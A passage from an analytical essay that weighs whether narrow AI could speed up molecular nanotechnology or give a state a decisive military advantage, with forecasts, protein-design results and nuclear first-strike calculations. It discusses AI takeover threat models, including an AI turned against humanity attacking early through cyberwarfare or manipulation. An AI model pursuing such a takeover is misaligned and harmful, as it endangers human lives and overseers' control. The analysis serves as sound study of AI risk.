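Rintamaki lists five milestones for molecular nanotechnology: placing atoms by mechanical force, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making motors, making assemblers, and producing the first object large enough to see. CBN has reached the first and begun the second. Rintamaki is enthusiastic about the field but intends to stay sceptical about the fifth until it happens.

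Few people have published numerical forecasts. The most careful are by Ben Snodin, who has a relevant PhD, worked on the question for about 20 months and published his estimates in 2022. He defined advanced nanotechnology broadly enough to include designs very different from Drexler's, and put the chance that it is possible at all at 20% to 70%. He guessed 5% to 25% for a version that could make complex products cheaply and quickly by Drexler's methods. His median arrival date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, was 2110. He thought the field had made perhaps a tenth of the necessary progress in 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

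Snodin warned repeatedly that his numbers were rough and unstable. He also thought unexpectedly fast progress with scanning microscopes was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to turn out easier than it looked. CBN's results are an example of such progress and justify somewhat shorter estimates than his, though he considered the remaining steps an enormous engineering challenge.

Later forecasts are much more optimistic but come from very few people. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41% in May 2026, with 13 traders. *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 45% in April 2025, with 19 traders. The second question requires everything the first does, plus products that cost no more than $1,000 a kilogram, so it should never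 be more likely. The different dates may explain part of the discrepancy, but with so few traders, I wouldn't rely on these prices to distinguish a 40% chance from a 10% chance.

Snodin's own estimate for 2040 was 4% to 5%, and most of it depended on AI. He gave a chance of only 1% to 2% that nanotechnology would arrive by then without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The rest came from multiplying three guesses:

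16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI then delivers it by 2040) ≈ 3%

The 16% looks low given AI progress since 2022. Raising it to 50% and changing nothing else gives 10%. The 40% is harder to revise because it depends on how much of the remaining work an AI could do by reasoning and how much would still require experiments done one at a time.

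## How much could AI speed up the development of nanotechnology?

The fastest proposed route to nanotechnology starts with proteins, the only complicated molecular machines that people can already order from a supplier. Drexler suggested it in a 1981 paper, five years before *Engines of Creation*. In the version that relies on AI, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI designs proteins that fold into chosen shapes and fit together in a chosen way.
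2. Existing suppliers make the proteins, which then assemble themselves.
3. The result is a crude machine that can hold reactive molecules in position. It is soft and works in water, but it can make parts out of something tougher than protein.
4. Those parts form a better machine, which makes better parts, and so on until the machines are stiff enough for the manufacturing described in *Nanosystems*.

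Each generation only has to be good enough to build the next. Engineers can also choose easy problems by discarding any design whose behaviour is hard to predict, while biologists have to explain whatever proteins nature supplies. Experience has supported this part of Drexler's argument. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, designed proteins often withstand heat, dissolve well and are easy for cells to produce.

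In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence going through the whole sequence. He guessed that it might take about a week once the AI could solve the protein folding problem, and noted that some suppliers already promised delivery within 72 hours.

Drexler is more cautious about the later steps. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed the obstacle that blocked the protein route for 40 years. But he expects a long series of further steps, from whole systems of proteins through several generations of materials and devices. He thinks AI will determine the pace of these steps, because "design will again be the bottleneck". He also tells readers to treat the article as a warning of what may come rather than a key part of his case about AI, since advances in robotics,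 production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

### What AI can do with proteins

For decades nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 came first by a wide margin in a blind test of predicting structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.096 nanometres, against 0.28 for the next best method. Google DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules.

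Drexler wanted to position molecules to within 0.1 nanometres, and the program's error is about the same size. But the error measures how well the program predicts a protein's usual shape, and a soft protein may still wobble too much to place an atom accurately.

Designing a new protein is the reverse problem. In the usual method, described in the 2026 article *Understanding the strengths and limitations of recombinant protein studies*, one AI model generates a backbone that meets some requirement, such as fitting against a chosen target, and a second finds a chain of amino acids likely to fold into it. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson and colleagues designed binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, and 19% of those they tested worked. Pacesa and colleagues reached an average of about 46% in *One-shot design of functional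 protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), though with different targets. Earlier methods often needed thousands of attempts to find one success.

A binder has no moving parts, but *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022) describes protein rings designed to turn around protein axles. All 26 rings that were made dissolved, but only six passed a first test of whether the right number of pieces had come together. The finished axles and rings could sit in different positions relative to each other, but no motor drove them in a chosen direction.

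These success rates are high enough to be useful if engineers can test each part separately. Suppose a machine needs 20 different parts and each design works 46% of the time. An engineer who tests the parts one by one will need about 43 designs in total. An engineer who can test only complete machines will need about 5.5 million, because all 20 parts have to work at once:

0.46²⁰ ≈ 0.00000018

So even a very good designer depends on tests between the steps. According to the 2026 article on protein studies, the limiting step has already moved from computation to experiments that establish what the new proteins do. This doesn't necessarily contradict Drexler, who was writing about later generations of machines that would use materials for which nobody has an equivalent of AlphaFold. Design may limit progress on those machines for a while before testing becomes the limit.

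### Can calculation replace experiments?

In the 2022 exchange about focused AI, one participant told Yudkowsky that he consistently leaves out the intermediate steps and the large amount of physical labour they would take. Published nanoscale results come from different laboratories, equipment and technicians. Many accounts of how matter behaves at that scale fit these results, and a superintelligence could list all of these accounts without knowing which was true.

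Probability theory supports this as far as it goes. If A and B are two accounts and D is the existing data, then:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

If the data are equally likely under A and B, the last fraction is 1, and the data favour neither account, however long the AI studies them. To tell which is right, someone has to do an experiment for which A and B predict different results.

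But a few experiments might be enough. If 1,024 accounts remain and each experiment gives a clean yes or no, ten well-chosen experiments can identify the right one, because each can rule out half of those left. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from evidence than they could. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Real experiments at the nanoscale are noisy, and the right account may be one that nobody has listed, so ten is a minimum. The two sides mainly disagree about how many more experiments than the minimum a very intelligent experimenter would need.

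An AI would not need a new theory to design molecular machines, because physicists have had the equations that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s. A critic of pivotal acts, who has worked on hardware and software systems, was therefore too pessimistic in comparing the problem to particle physics, where researchers eventually have to build a collider to decide between theories. The AI would still need to solve the known equations, and the computation required for an exact solution grows so quickly with the number of electrons that chemists use approximations for all but the smallest molecules.

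Small errors in these approximations can matter a great deal. If a calculation gets the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by ΔE, it gets the speed wrong by a factor of about

e^(ΔE / kT)

where kT is the thermal energy, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts, which is common with the cheaper methods, makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of almost 50. A designer can choose reactions with large safety margins, as Drexler would. But in CBN's experiments with carbon, the calculated bond energies favoured the wrong outcome by only 0.06 electronvolts, so the margins are not always large.

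Drexler also says that standard molecular dynamics programs, which calculate the forces between atoms, can easily model the machinery. That is reasonable for bearings and arms, but the usual programs do not model bonds breaking or forming, so someone would have to check the crucial step of the process another way.

AlphaFold, which looks like the best evidence that AI can skip experiments, learned to predict protein structures from experimental data instead of working them out from physics. Experimenters had spent half a century determining the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from. Nobody has a comparable archive for placing atoms with a tool. CBN's published papers describe several hundred attempts, on a few kinds of surface. A project that wanted an AlphaFold for molecular manufacturing would probably have to produce the data first.

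In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory considers what would limit science if AI did nearly all the thinking. He raises the objection that capable AI should also be better at choosing and interpreting experiments. He agrees, but answers that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model".

AI may speed up research much more in fields that need no physical measurements. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks of a certain kind, with 126 entries. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, affecting 80 of the entries. He cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the count does not prove AI was responsible. A computer can propose a network and check it within the same program, but someone has to make a proposed molecular machine before it can be tested.

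### The disputed materials

In materials science, AI prediction has gotten far ahead of testing. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI called GNoME to look for stable crystals, which would not release energy by breaking up into other compounds. They reported 2.2 million candidates, of which about 381,000 remained stable when compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

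Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The list might still help researchers decide where to look, but 381,000 candidates are many more than anyone can test.

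A second dispute concerned the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which used robots to mix and heat powders, and AI to choose the recipes and interpret X-ray measurements of the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues then examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assigned each element its own position, and the automatic analysis had not detected the difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that experiments provide data, not conclusions, so a loop without sound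 interpretation only automates measurement.

The same problem seems to have recurred in 2025. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft asked an AI for a crystal with a particular stiffness, and collaborators made one whose measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt replied that the material was the disordered form of a compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that the AI's training data had included it.

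These mistakes would be serious in molecular manufacturing, because a laboratory that cannot tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one would not notice that it was building its machines incorrectly. Newer AI may well do better. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a page of test results and news, announced in October 2026 that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had found two candidates for semiconductors that are magnetic at room temperature. Someone still has to make these materials and measure their properties to confirm this.

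### What Amdahl's law implies

A rule from computing gives a rough idea of how much all this matters. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered a program of which only one part can run faster. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

However large k becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents and treats the unfamiliar part of a task as the part that stays slow.

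If half the time in a nanotechnology project is spent on reasoning and design, and AI makes that work 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Making the reasoning and design a million times faster would hardly change this.

AI could also shorten the other half by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best available measurement of this ability. It tested models and people on eight open-ended problems in AI research and separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model or person described each experiment, and a fixed coding agent ran it on a single chip and reported the result. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less experimental computing time.

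If that figure applied to nanotechnology, the slow half would shrink by the same factor:

1 / (0.5/2.3 + 0.5/100) ≈ 4.5

Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% interval for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which would give a total speed-up anywhere from 2.3 to 8.4. They also measured AI research, not chemistry, and deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, neither of which an experimenter has when using a microscope at 4 kelvin.

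The table shows how much depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. It assumes a project that would take 80 years without AI. That is roughly the time left until Snodin's median date of 2110, although his estimate already allowed for some help from AI.

| Share that AI makes 100 times faster | The rest of the work | Total speed-up | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Unchanged | 1.01 | 79 years |
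| 50% | Unchanged | 2.0 | 40 years |
| 50% | 2.3 times faster | 4.5 | 18 years |
| 90% | Unchanged | 9.2 | 9 years |
| 99% | Unchanged | 50 | 1.6 years |

The critic who made the comparison with colliders would choose something like the first row. In his experience, thinking of a solution takes less than 1% of the engineering effort, and the rest goes into finding out why it does not work and fixing it. But much of that fixing is also thinking, which an AI could do. An optimist would choose the last row, believing that a good enough designer needs few tests. Nobody has measured the share for nanotechnology, and it probably differs between the protein stage and the later ones.

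The plan to prevent dangerous AI needs something close to the last row. Yudkowsky allowed at most two years between the first AGI and when too many actors have one. To fit an 80-year project into two years, AI would have to speed it up 40 times, so the parts it cannot speed up must take less than two years in total.

AI is quickly getting better at choosing experiments, which is the best reason to think the middle rows may soon be out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would raise the 2.3 to 37 and the total speed-up to about 54. However, the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency trend also seems unlikely to continue for long in a laboratory, because a project that already runs only the necessary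 experiments cannot cut any more.

### An AI-designed drug in the clinic

For example, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein that the drug acts on. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the company takes 12 to 18 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. The company makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the company's own comparisons, but if they are right, AI saves one to three years at this stage.

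The later stages have taken much longer:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Start of the project to first tests in people | 30 months |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients treated for 12 weeks | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| First patient treated in Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Phase 3 treatment, about 320 patients | 52 weeks each |

According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, enrolling the patients for the Phase 2a trial took nine months, three times as long as treating each one. The company announced the first Phase 3 dose in September 2026. Treatment in that trial lasts a year, so the first patient will not finish until September 2027, and any approval would have to come after the whole trial. Even if an AI had designed the drug instantly, testing the effects of a year of treatment would still have taken at least a year.

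Molecular machines would not need a regulator's approval, and a secret project would not ask for it. Chemical reactions also happen much faster than a lung disease progresses. The delays in building a nanofactory would therefore be shorter than the drug's. The drug is a better guide to the machines in "burn all GPUs", which would have to be harmless to people. The machines' owners could learn within hours whether they destroy chips, but would need much longer to learn whether they are safe to breathe in.

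### Robots and parallel experiments

Cheap automated experiments could remove some of these delays. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated laboratories and contract research firms as services that an AI could call much as one program calls another. According to the paper, fields will speed up by different amounts, depending on how much each can reduce its testing bottleneck.

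OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The AI proposed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and the AI used the results to plan the next set. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. This is promising for the first stage of the protein route, which needs this kind of work. DeBardeleben thinks such laboratories are most useful where researchers can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and protein chemistry is one of the easiest places to do that. Building the first arm of a new kind of machine is much harder to standardise.

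The six rounds also show the limit of doing many experiments at once. Running 6,000 tests together helps if the researchers already know which 6,000 they want. It does not let the second round begin before the first has finished. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction about computing, since a longer run allows more rounds of learning while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. The minimum length of a project is therefore about

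number of rounds × time per round

In an invented example, the project needs five generations of tools, each generation needs 20 rounds, and each round takes a week. The project then lasts 100 weeks, even with unlimited robots and an AI that thinks instantly. If the AI needs 2.3 times fewer rounds, the project takes about 43 weeks, well within Yudkowsky's two years. With the same reduction but month-long rounds, it takes more than three and a half years.

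Waiting for new equipment can add more time. The same critic points out that standard electronic components used to take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the chip shortage of the early 2020s. Making a chip in an existing factory takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks. If each of the five generations needed one new instrument with a 15-week wait, that would add 75 weeks. The project could not order everything in advance, because engineers design a product first and then the machinery to make it.

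The protein route avoids this at the start because the suppliers already have their machines. A government could also pay to go to the front of the queue, and a project could build many versions of an instrument at once in case some fail. These measures would shorten the waits, but they cost money and need people. The critic notes that even highly automated factories rely on workers to supply materials, change over the machinery and finish the products.

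Economists make a version of this argument. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on the tasks AI does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied this to research in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that researchers do much more than abstract reasoning, including hands-on work with equipment, and that an AI that could fully replace them could already do most other jobs.

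Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar are more optimistic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They suggest that AI could first direct human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots could then take over the manual work, and the number of factories run entirely by robots might double about once a year. They place nanotechnology last, with machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

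There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps researchers. The best-known figure came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI. In May 2025, MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

Both sides of the economic debate are a problem for the narrow version of the plan. Erdil and Barnett think an AI that can automate research will be general, and Davidson and Hadshar assume, in their account of robot factories, that AI can already do all the thinking in the economy. A project with only a narrow AI designer would have neither a general AI researcher nor a robot workforce. It would have to hire chemists, technicians and machinists for everything the designer could not do, and they would work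 at the usual speed.

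## What other decisive advantages might narrow AI give?

A project that cannot wait for nanotechnology might use narrow AI to improve existing capabilities. Turchin lists molecular manufacturing as only one of many routes to a decisive advantage. The others include intelligence gathering, codebreaking, cyber operations, strategic planning, cheap mass-produced weapons and persuasion, all of which states already use. It is far from clear that improving them would let one state prevent every other state from building dangerous AI.

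### Major and decisive advantages

The distinction between a major and a decisive strategic advantage comes from Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). A major advantage falls short of world domination but is enough to cause serious global damage and kill at least ten million people.

Sotala introduced the idea of a major advantage because an AI that turned against humanity might not wait until it was sure of winning. If it expected a rival AI to move first, it might attack despite a poor chance of success, and even a failed attack could kill hundreds of millions of people. Turchin applies Sotala's terms to states that own a narrow AI. These states could face similar pressure, because a government that expects to lose its lead within a year has a reason to act before it is ready.

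Sotala also gives the best argument that a narrow system might be enough. To take over the world, an AI would need to be superhuman only at certain "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends on how good the world's defences are.

But a merely major advantage would do little to prevent dangerous AI. As Sotala points out, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Several governments could therefore kill ten million people, yet none of them can tell the others what research to allow. A narrow AI that only made its owner more destructive would leave the owner in the same position. To stop rival AI projects, a state must be able to make other states comply without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

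### How large a lead would be enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a project's chance of dominating depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leaders in some past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A rival six months behind stays close throughout a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-week takeoff the leader finishes before the rival starts.

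The effect is easy to calculate for steady growth. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 if capability doubles once a year and 64 if it doubles every month.

Christiano replied in a guest contribution to Grace's summary that small groups rarely dominate through technology, because bigger groups copy or buy it and then overtake them. He estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is just over 13 doublings, so a six-month lead would be enough only if productivity doubled about every two weeks. One commenter objected that a project would only need to overpower the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the project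 smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would probably confiscate a dominant company's assets before the company could seize theirs.

This reply is weaker against Turchin's plan, in which a nuclear superpower owns the project and starts with an army and a very large budget. But Bostrom's argument is also weaker in that case, because a narrow AI that designs weapons or finds submarines does not necessarily improve itself, so its owner's lead does not automatically grow.

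Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued that a decisive lead does not require a sudden jump. He used historical analogies to make this case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The basic idea is that if technology advances ten times faster than now, a rival one year behind is missing ten years of progress at today's pace. However, copying may speed up too, and if it also becomes ten times faster, the one-year lag shrinks to about five weeks and the leader is no better off than before.

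Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when an economic lead in AGI fades and when it grows. Without its hardware and capital, the model reduces to two gaps between the leader and the follower, one in the quality of their AI (x) and one in how widely they use it (z):

dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x − b·z

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, for example through imitation. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how strongly a better AI leads to wider use. When a and b are positive, the lead fades if a·b is greater than β·ρ and grows if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's examples, a·b is 0.0625 and β·ρ is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, a·b is 0.04 and β·ρ is 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though its AI is no more productive than a person and doesn't improve itself.

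So a lead can become permanent without an intelligence explosion. But the AI in Sytsma's simulations can replace human labour completely, which makes it general. The simulations also run for 20 years, and a state trying to prevent a loss of control might not have that long. They assume that the AI works reliably and that nobody loses control of it.

### Turchin's routes

Turchin emphasizes information most. An AI could examine far more satellite images, intercepted messages and personal records than human analysts can. A state with enough of this "informational dominance" would know its enemies' secrets, including where they keep their nuclear weapons. Codebreaking would also let it read their encrypted messages. AI's recent results in mathematics make an unexpected advance in codebreaking more plausible than it was in 2018, but a state that suspects a weakness can change its ciphers or keep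 its most important secrets off networks.

Cyber operations could also damage an enemy's equipment. Turchin's example is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably disabled about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. The operation also alerted other states to this kind of attack, and a cyber weapon that works very well once may work much less well the next time.

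Turchin imagines an AI that plans geopolitical strategy the way AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays Go. He concedes that this would need a detailed model of the world and that nobody is likely to build a perfect one without AGI. Go also has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full, whereas in a war each side hides its forces and invents new ones.

Cheap mass manufacturing would give its owner physical force. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), lists quantity versus quality as one of its four competitions. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones defeat better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War era, which assumes that each side's losses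 are proportional to the number of enemy weapons firing at it. Fighting strength then grows with the square of the number of weapons, so a force ten times larger wins unless each weapon on the smaller side is more than a hundred times as effective.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* goes much further and describes a future in which robot factories produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But it also assumes a billion superintelligent scientists and fully automated labour, so it is not a forecast about narrow AI. A state with only a narrow AI for design would still need ordinary factories and workers.

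To support the case for persuasion, Turchin cites the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which he says "supposedly" helped to decide the 2016 US presidential election. Britain's data regulator later found that the firm had mostly used standard commercial methods. Even if an AI could swing elections, this would be a slow way to control China, which does not hold competitive elections and is one of the two countries the plan would most need to control.

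Turchin thinks a decisive advantage would require combining several routes, which is hard to do quickly because they differ in speed and secrecy. A state could improve its analysis of existing intelligence almost overnight without anyone noticing, but drone factories and missile defences take years to build, and rivals can watch the construction from space.

### Why an intelligence service?

Turchin expects an intelligence service to be the first to gain a decisive advantage from narrow AI because it already has most of what a data-intensive system needs, such as sensors, private data, computers, secrecy and money. In 2018 he estimated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had around 40,000 employees and a budget of about $10 billion a year. He concluded that such an agency would always be ahead of public research because it can read everything that universities and companies publish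 without publishing anything itself. Its government also has nuclear weapons and a lasting interest in dominating its rivals, or at least in not being dominated.

Codebreaking supports this argument better than AI does. One commenter on the paper, who had worked in cryptography, thought the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in that field. Turchin replied that an agency so far ahead in AI should already be close to AGI, and asked why it would have missed the opportunity if it was not. The commenter saw no reason to think the NSA had such a lead in AI, since it had mainly recruited pure mathematicians.

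By 2026 the best-known advanced models came from companies. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the US government in June, the government restricted access to it. The government may also have had secret systems, but an intelligence service now seems more likely to take over or adapt a company's general model than to build a better one from scratch. That would give it a lead over other governments only while those governments' own companies were behind.

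Turchin judges that any decisive advantage would last at most about a year, but he supports this only by pointing to fierce competition and the approach of AGI. The limit probably depends on how the advantage is gained. A rival might replace a broken cipher in weeks but need years to match a large drone industry.

### Would the leader know?

In Turchin's account, a government would learn that it is ahead through superior intelligence gathering. His example is the Allied attack on Enigma, the German cipher machine. Alan Turing and colleagues built electromechanical devices called bombes to search for its settings. Turing inferred that an enemy with such machines would have adopted harder codes.

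The British did not behave this way. They had the bombes and knew what good codebreakers could do, yet from early 1942 until June 1943 they protected Atlantic convoys with a cipher that German naval codebreakers were often reading. A state that keeps using weak codes may therefore still be good at breaking other people's. The Germans did adopt a harder code in February 1942, when their Atlantic submarines began using a fourth Enigma rotor, and the Allies could not read most of that traffic for about ten months.

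Breaking enemy codes gave the Allies a very valuable advantage, but they still needed years of fighting to win. They also had to use it sparingly. They sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane to "discover" a convoy they already knew about, so that the enemy would not suspect its codes had been broken.

Turchin hopes that a state able to disarm its rivals could make them surrender and accept inspections without a war, though he thinks it might first have to demonstrate its ability. That would be a serious problem for coercion if the ability depended on secretly knowing where a rival's submarines are. The rival may not believe the state without proof, but proof would let the rival move the submarines and look for the leak.

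### Destroying every weapon

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle for all these routes. A state with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. To dominate such a state by force, an attacker would have to destroy all its nuclear weapons, prevent it from launching them or shoot them down in flight.

Suppose the defender has N weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability q. The chance of destroying them all is

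P = q^N

| Number of weapons | q = 99% | q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, an average of three out of 300 would survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need about a 99.965% chance of destroying each one.

The weapons' fates would not be independent. If the attack depends on one new method that works on everything 99% of the time and otherwise fails completely, the chance of total success is 99%, not 5%, but in the other 1% of cases all 300 weapons survive. Dependence can also lower the chance of total success. The first explosions may warn the remaining crews to move or launch, or the defender may always keep three weapons somewhere the attacker cannot reach. With three weapons always out of reach, the average chance of destruction per weapon could still be 99%, but the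 chance of destroying them all would be zero. The attacker cannot tell from the 99% figure alone which case applies.

Weapons can also share a hiding place. If the 300 warheads are on ten submarines and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each submarine, the chance of finding all ten is about 90%, but missing one would leave 30 warheads.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why they doubt AI will change this soon. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but that would require enormous numbers of sensors, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

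AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks, because it can learn to recognise them from existing images. But the defender can use cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, nets over roads and faster driving, without having AI as good as the attacker's. Heitzenrater and colleagues list deception among the things that militaries should use AI for, so AI may also help the defender hide the missiles.

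An attacker could instead disrupt the enemy's command system, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help with this. But the attacker can't test a cyberattack on the real network without risking war. Some states have also prepared to retaliate even if they lose their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

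Missile defence is usually hopeless against hundreds of missiles, but it could help against the few that survive a first strike. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 missiles and a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor, all independently. On average one missile in a thousand gets through, and the defence raises the chance that none does from 5% to 74%. This is probably the best technical case for a disarming attack, but it requires defences nobody has. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

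The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A leading state could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than a weaker state could build countermeasures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make submarines and missiles easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could attack them and their command systems unusually fast.

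Navies replace submarines slowly, which makes this more worrying. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. A paper from OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned submarines would not yet have been on its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the scenario shows how a defender could fall behind even if it noticed the danger.

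Russia and China are already adapting their forces to guarantee that they could retaliate despite better American precision weapons and missile defences, according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The summary also reports that their leaders generally think the balance is moving in their favour. If they do, American claims of an AI advantage may not frighten them into submission.

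A state might settle for destroying nearly all of a rival's weapons. With 300 independent weapons and q at 99%, the chance that no more than five survive is about 92%. Winter-Levy explains that US policy has long favoured limiting damage in this way, while most academic theorists think that even a few surviving weapons make victory meaningless. A government that truly believed a rival's AI would kill everyone might accept the loss of several cities, but few leaders are likely to be that certain.

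*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this choice into a formula. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking, the strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory is at least

V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

If retaliation is the only downside, an attack with a 37% chance of success breaks even when victory is worth 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. With a 5% chance, victory must be worth 19 times that damage. The paper argues that an AGI race is more dangerous than a nuclear standoff, because whoever gets aligned AGI first would dominate so completely that the loser could not strike back. But this assumes that AGI has already overcome the rival's nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

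A project working toward such a capability could provoke a war long before its AI was good enough to win one. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes an earlier RAND study, based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, which found that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could badly undermine a state's sense of security. That state might build more weapons or consider striking first.

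Economic power does not easily overcome deterrence either. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes.

### The American nuclear monopoly

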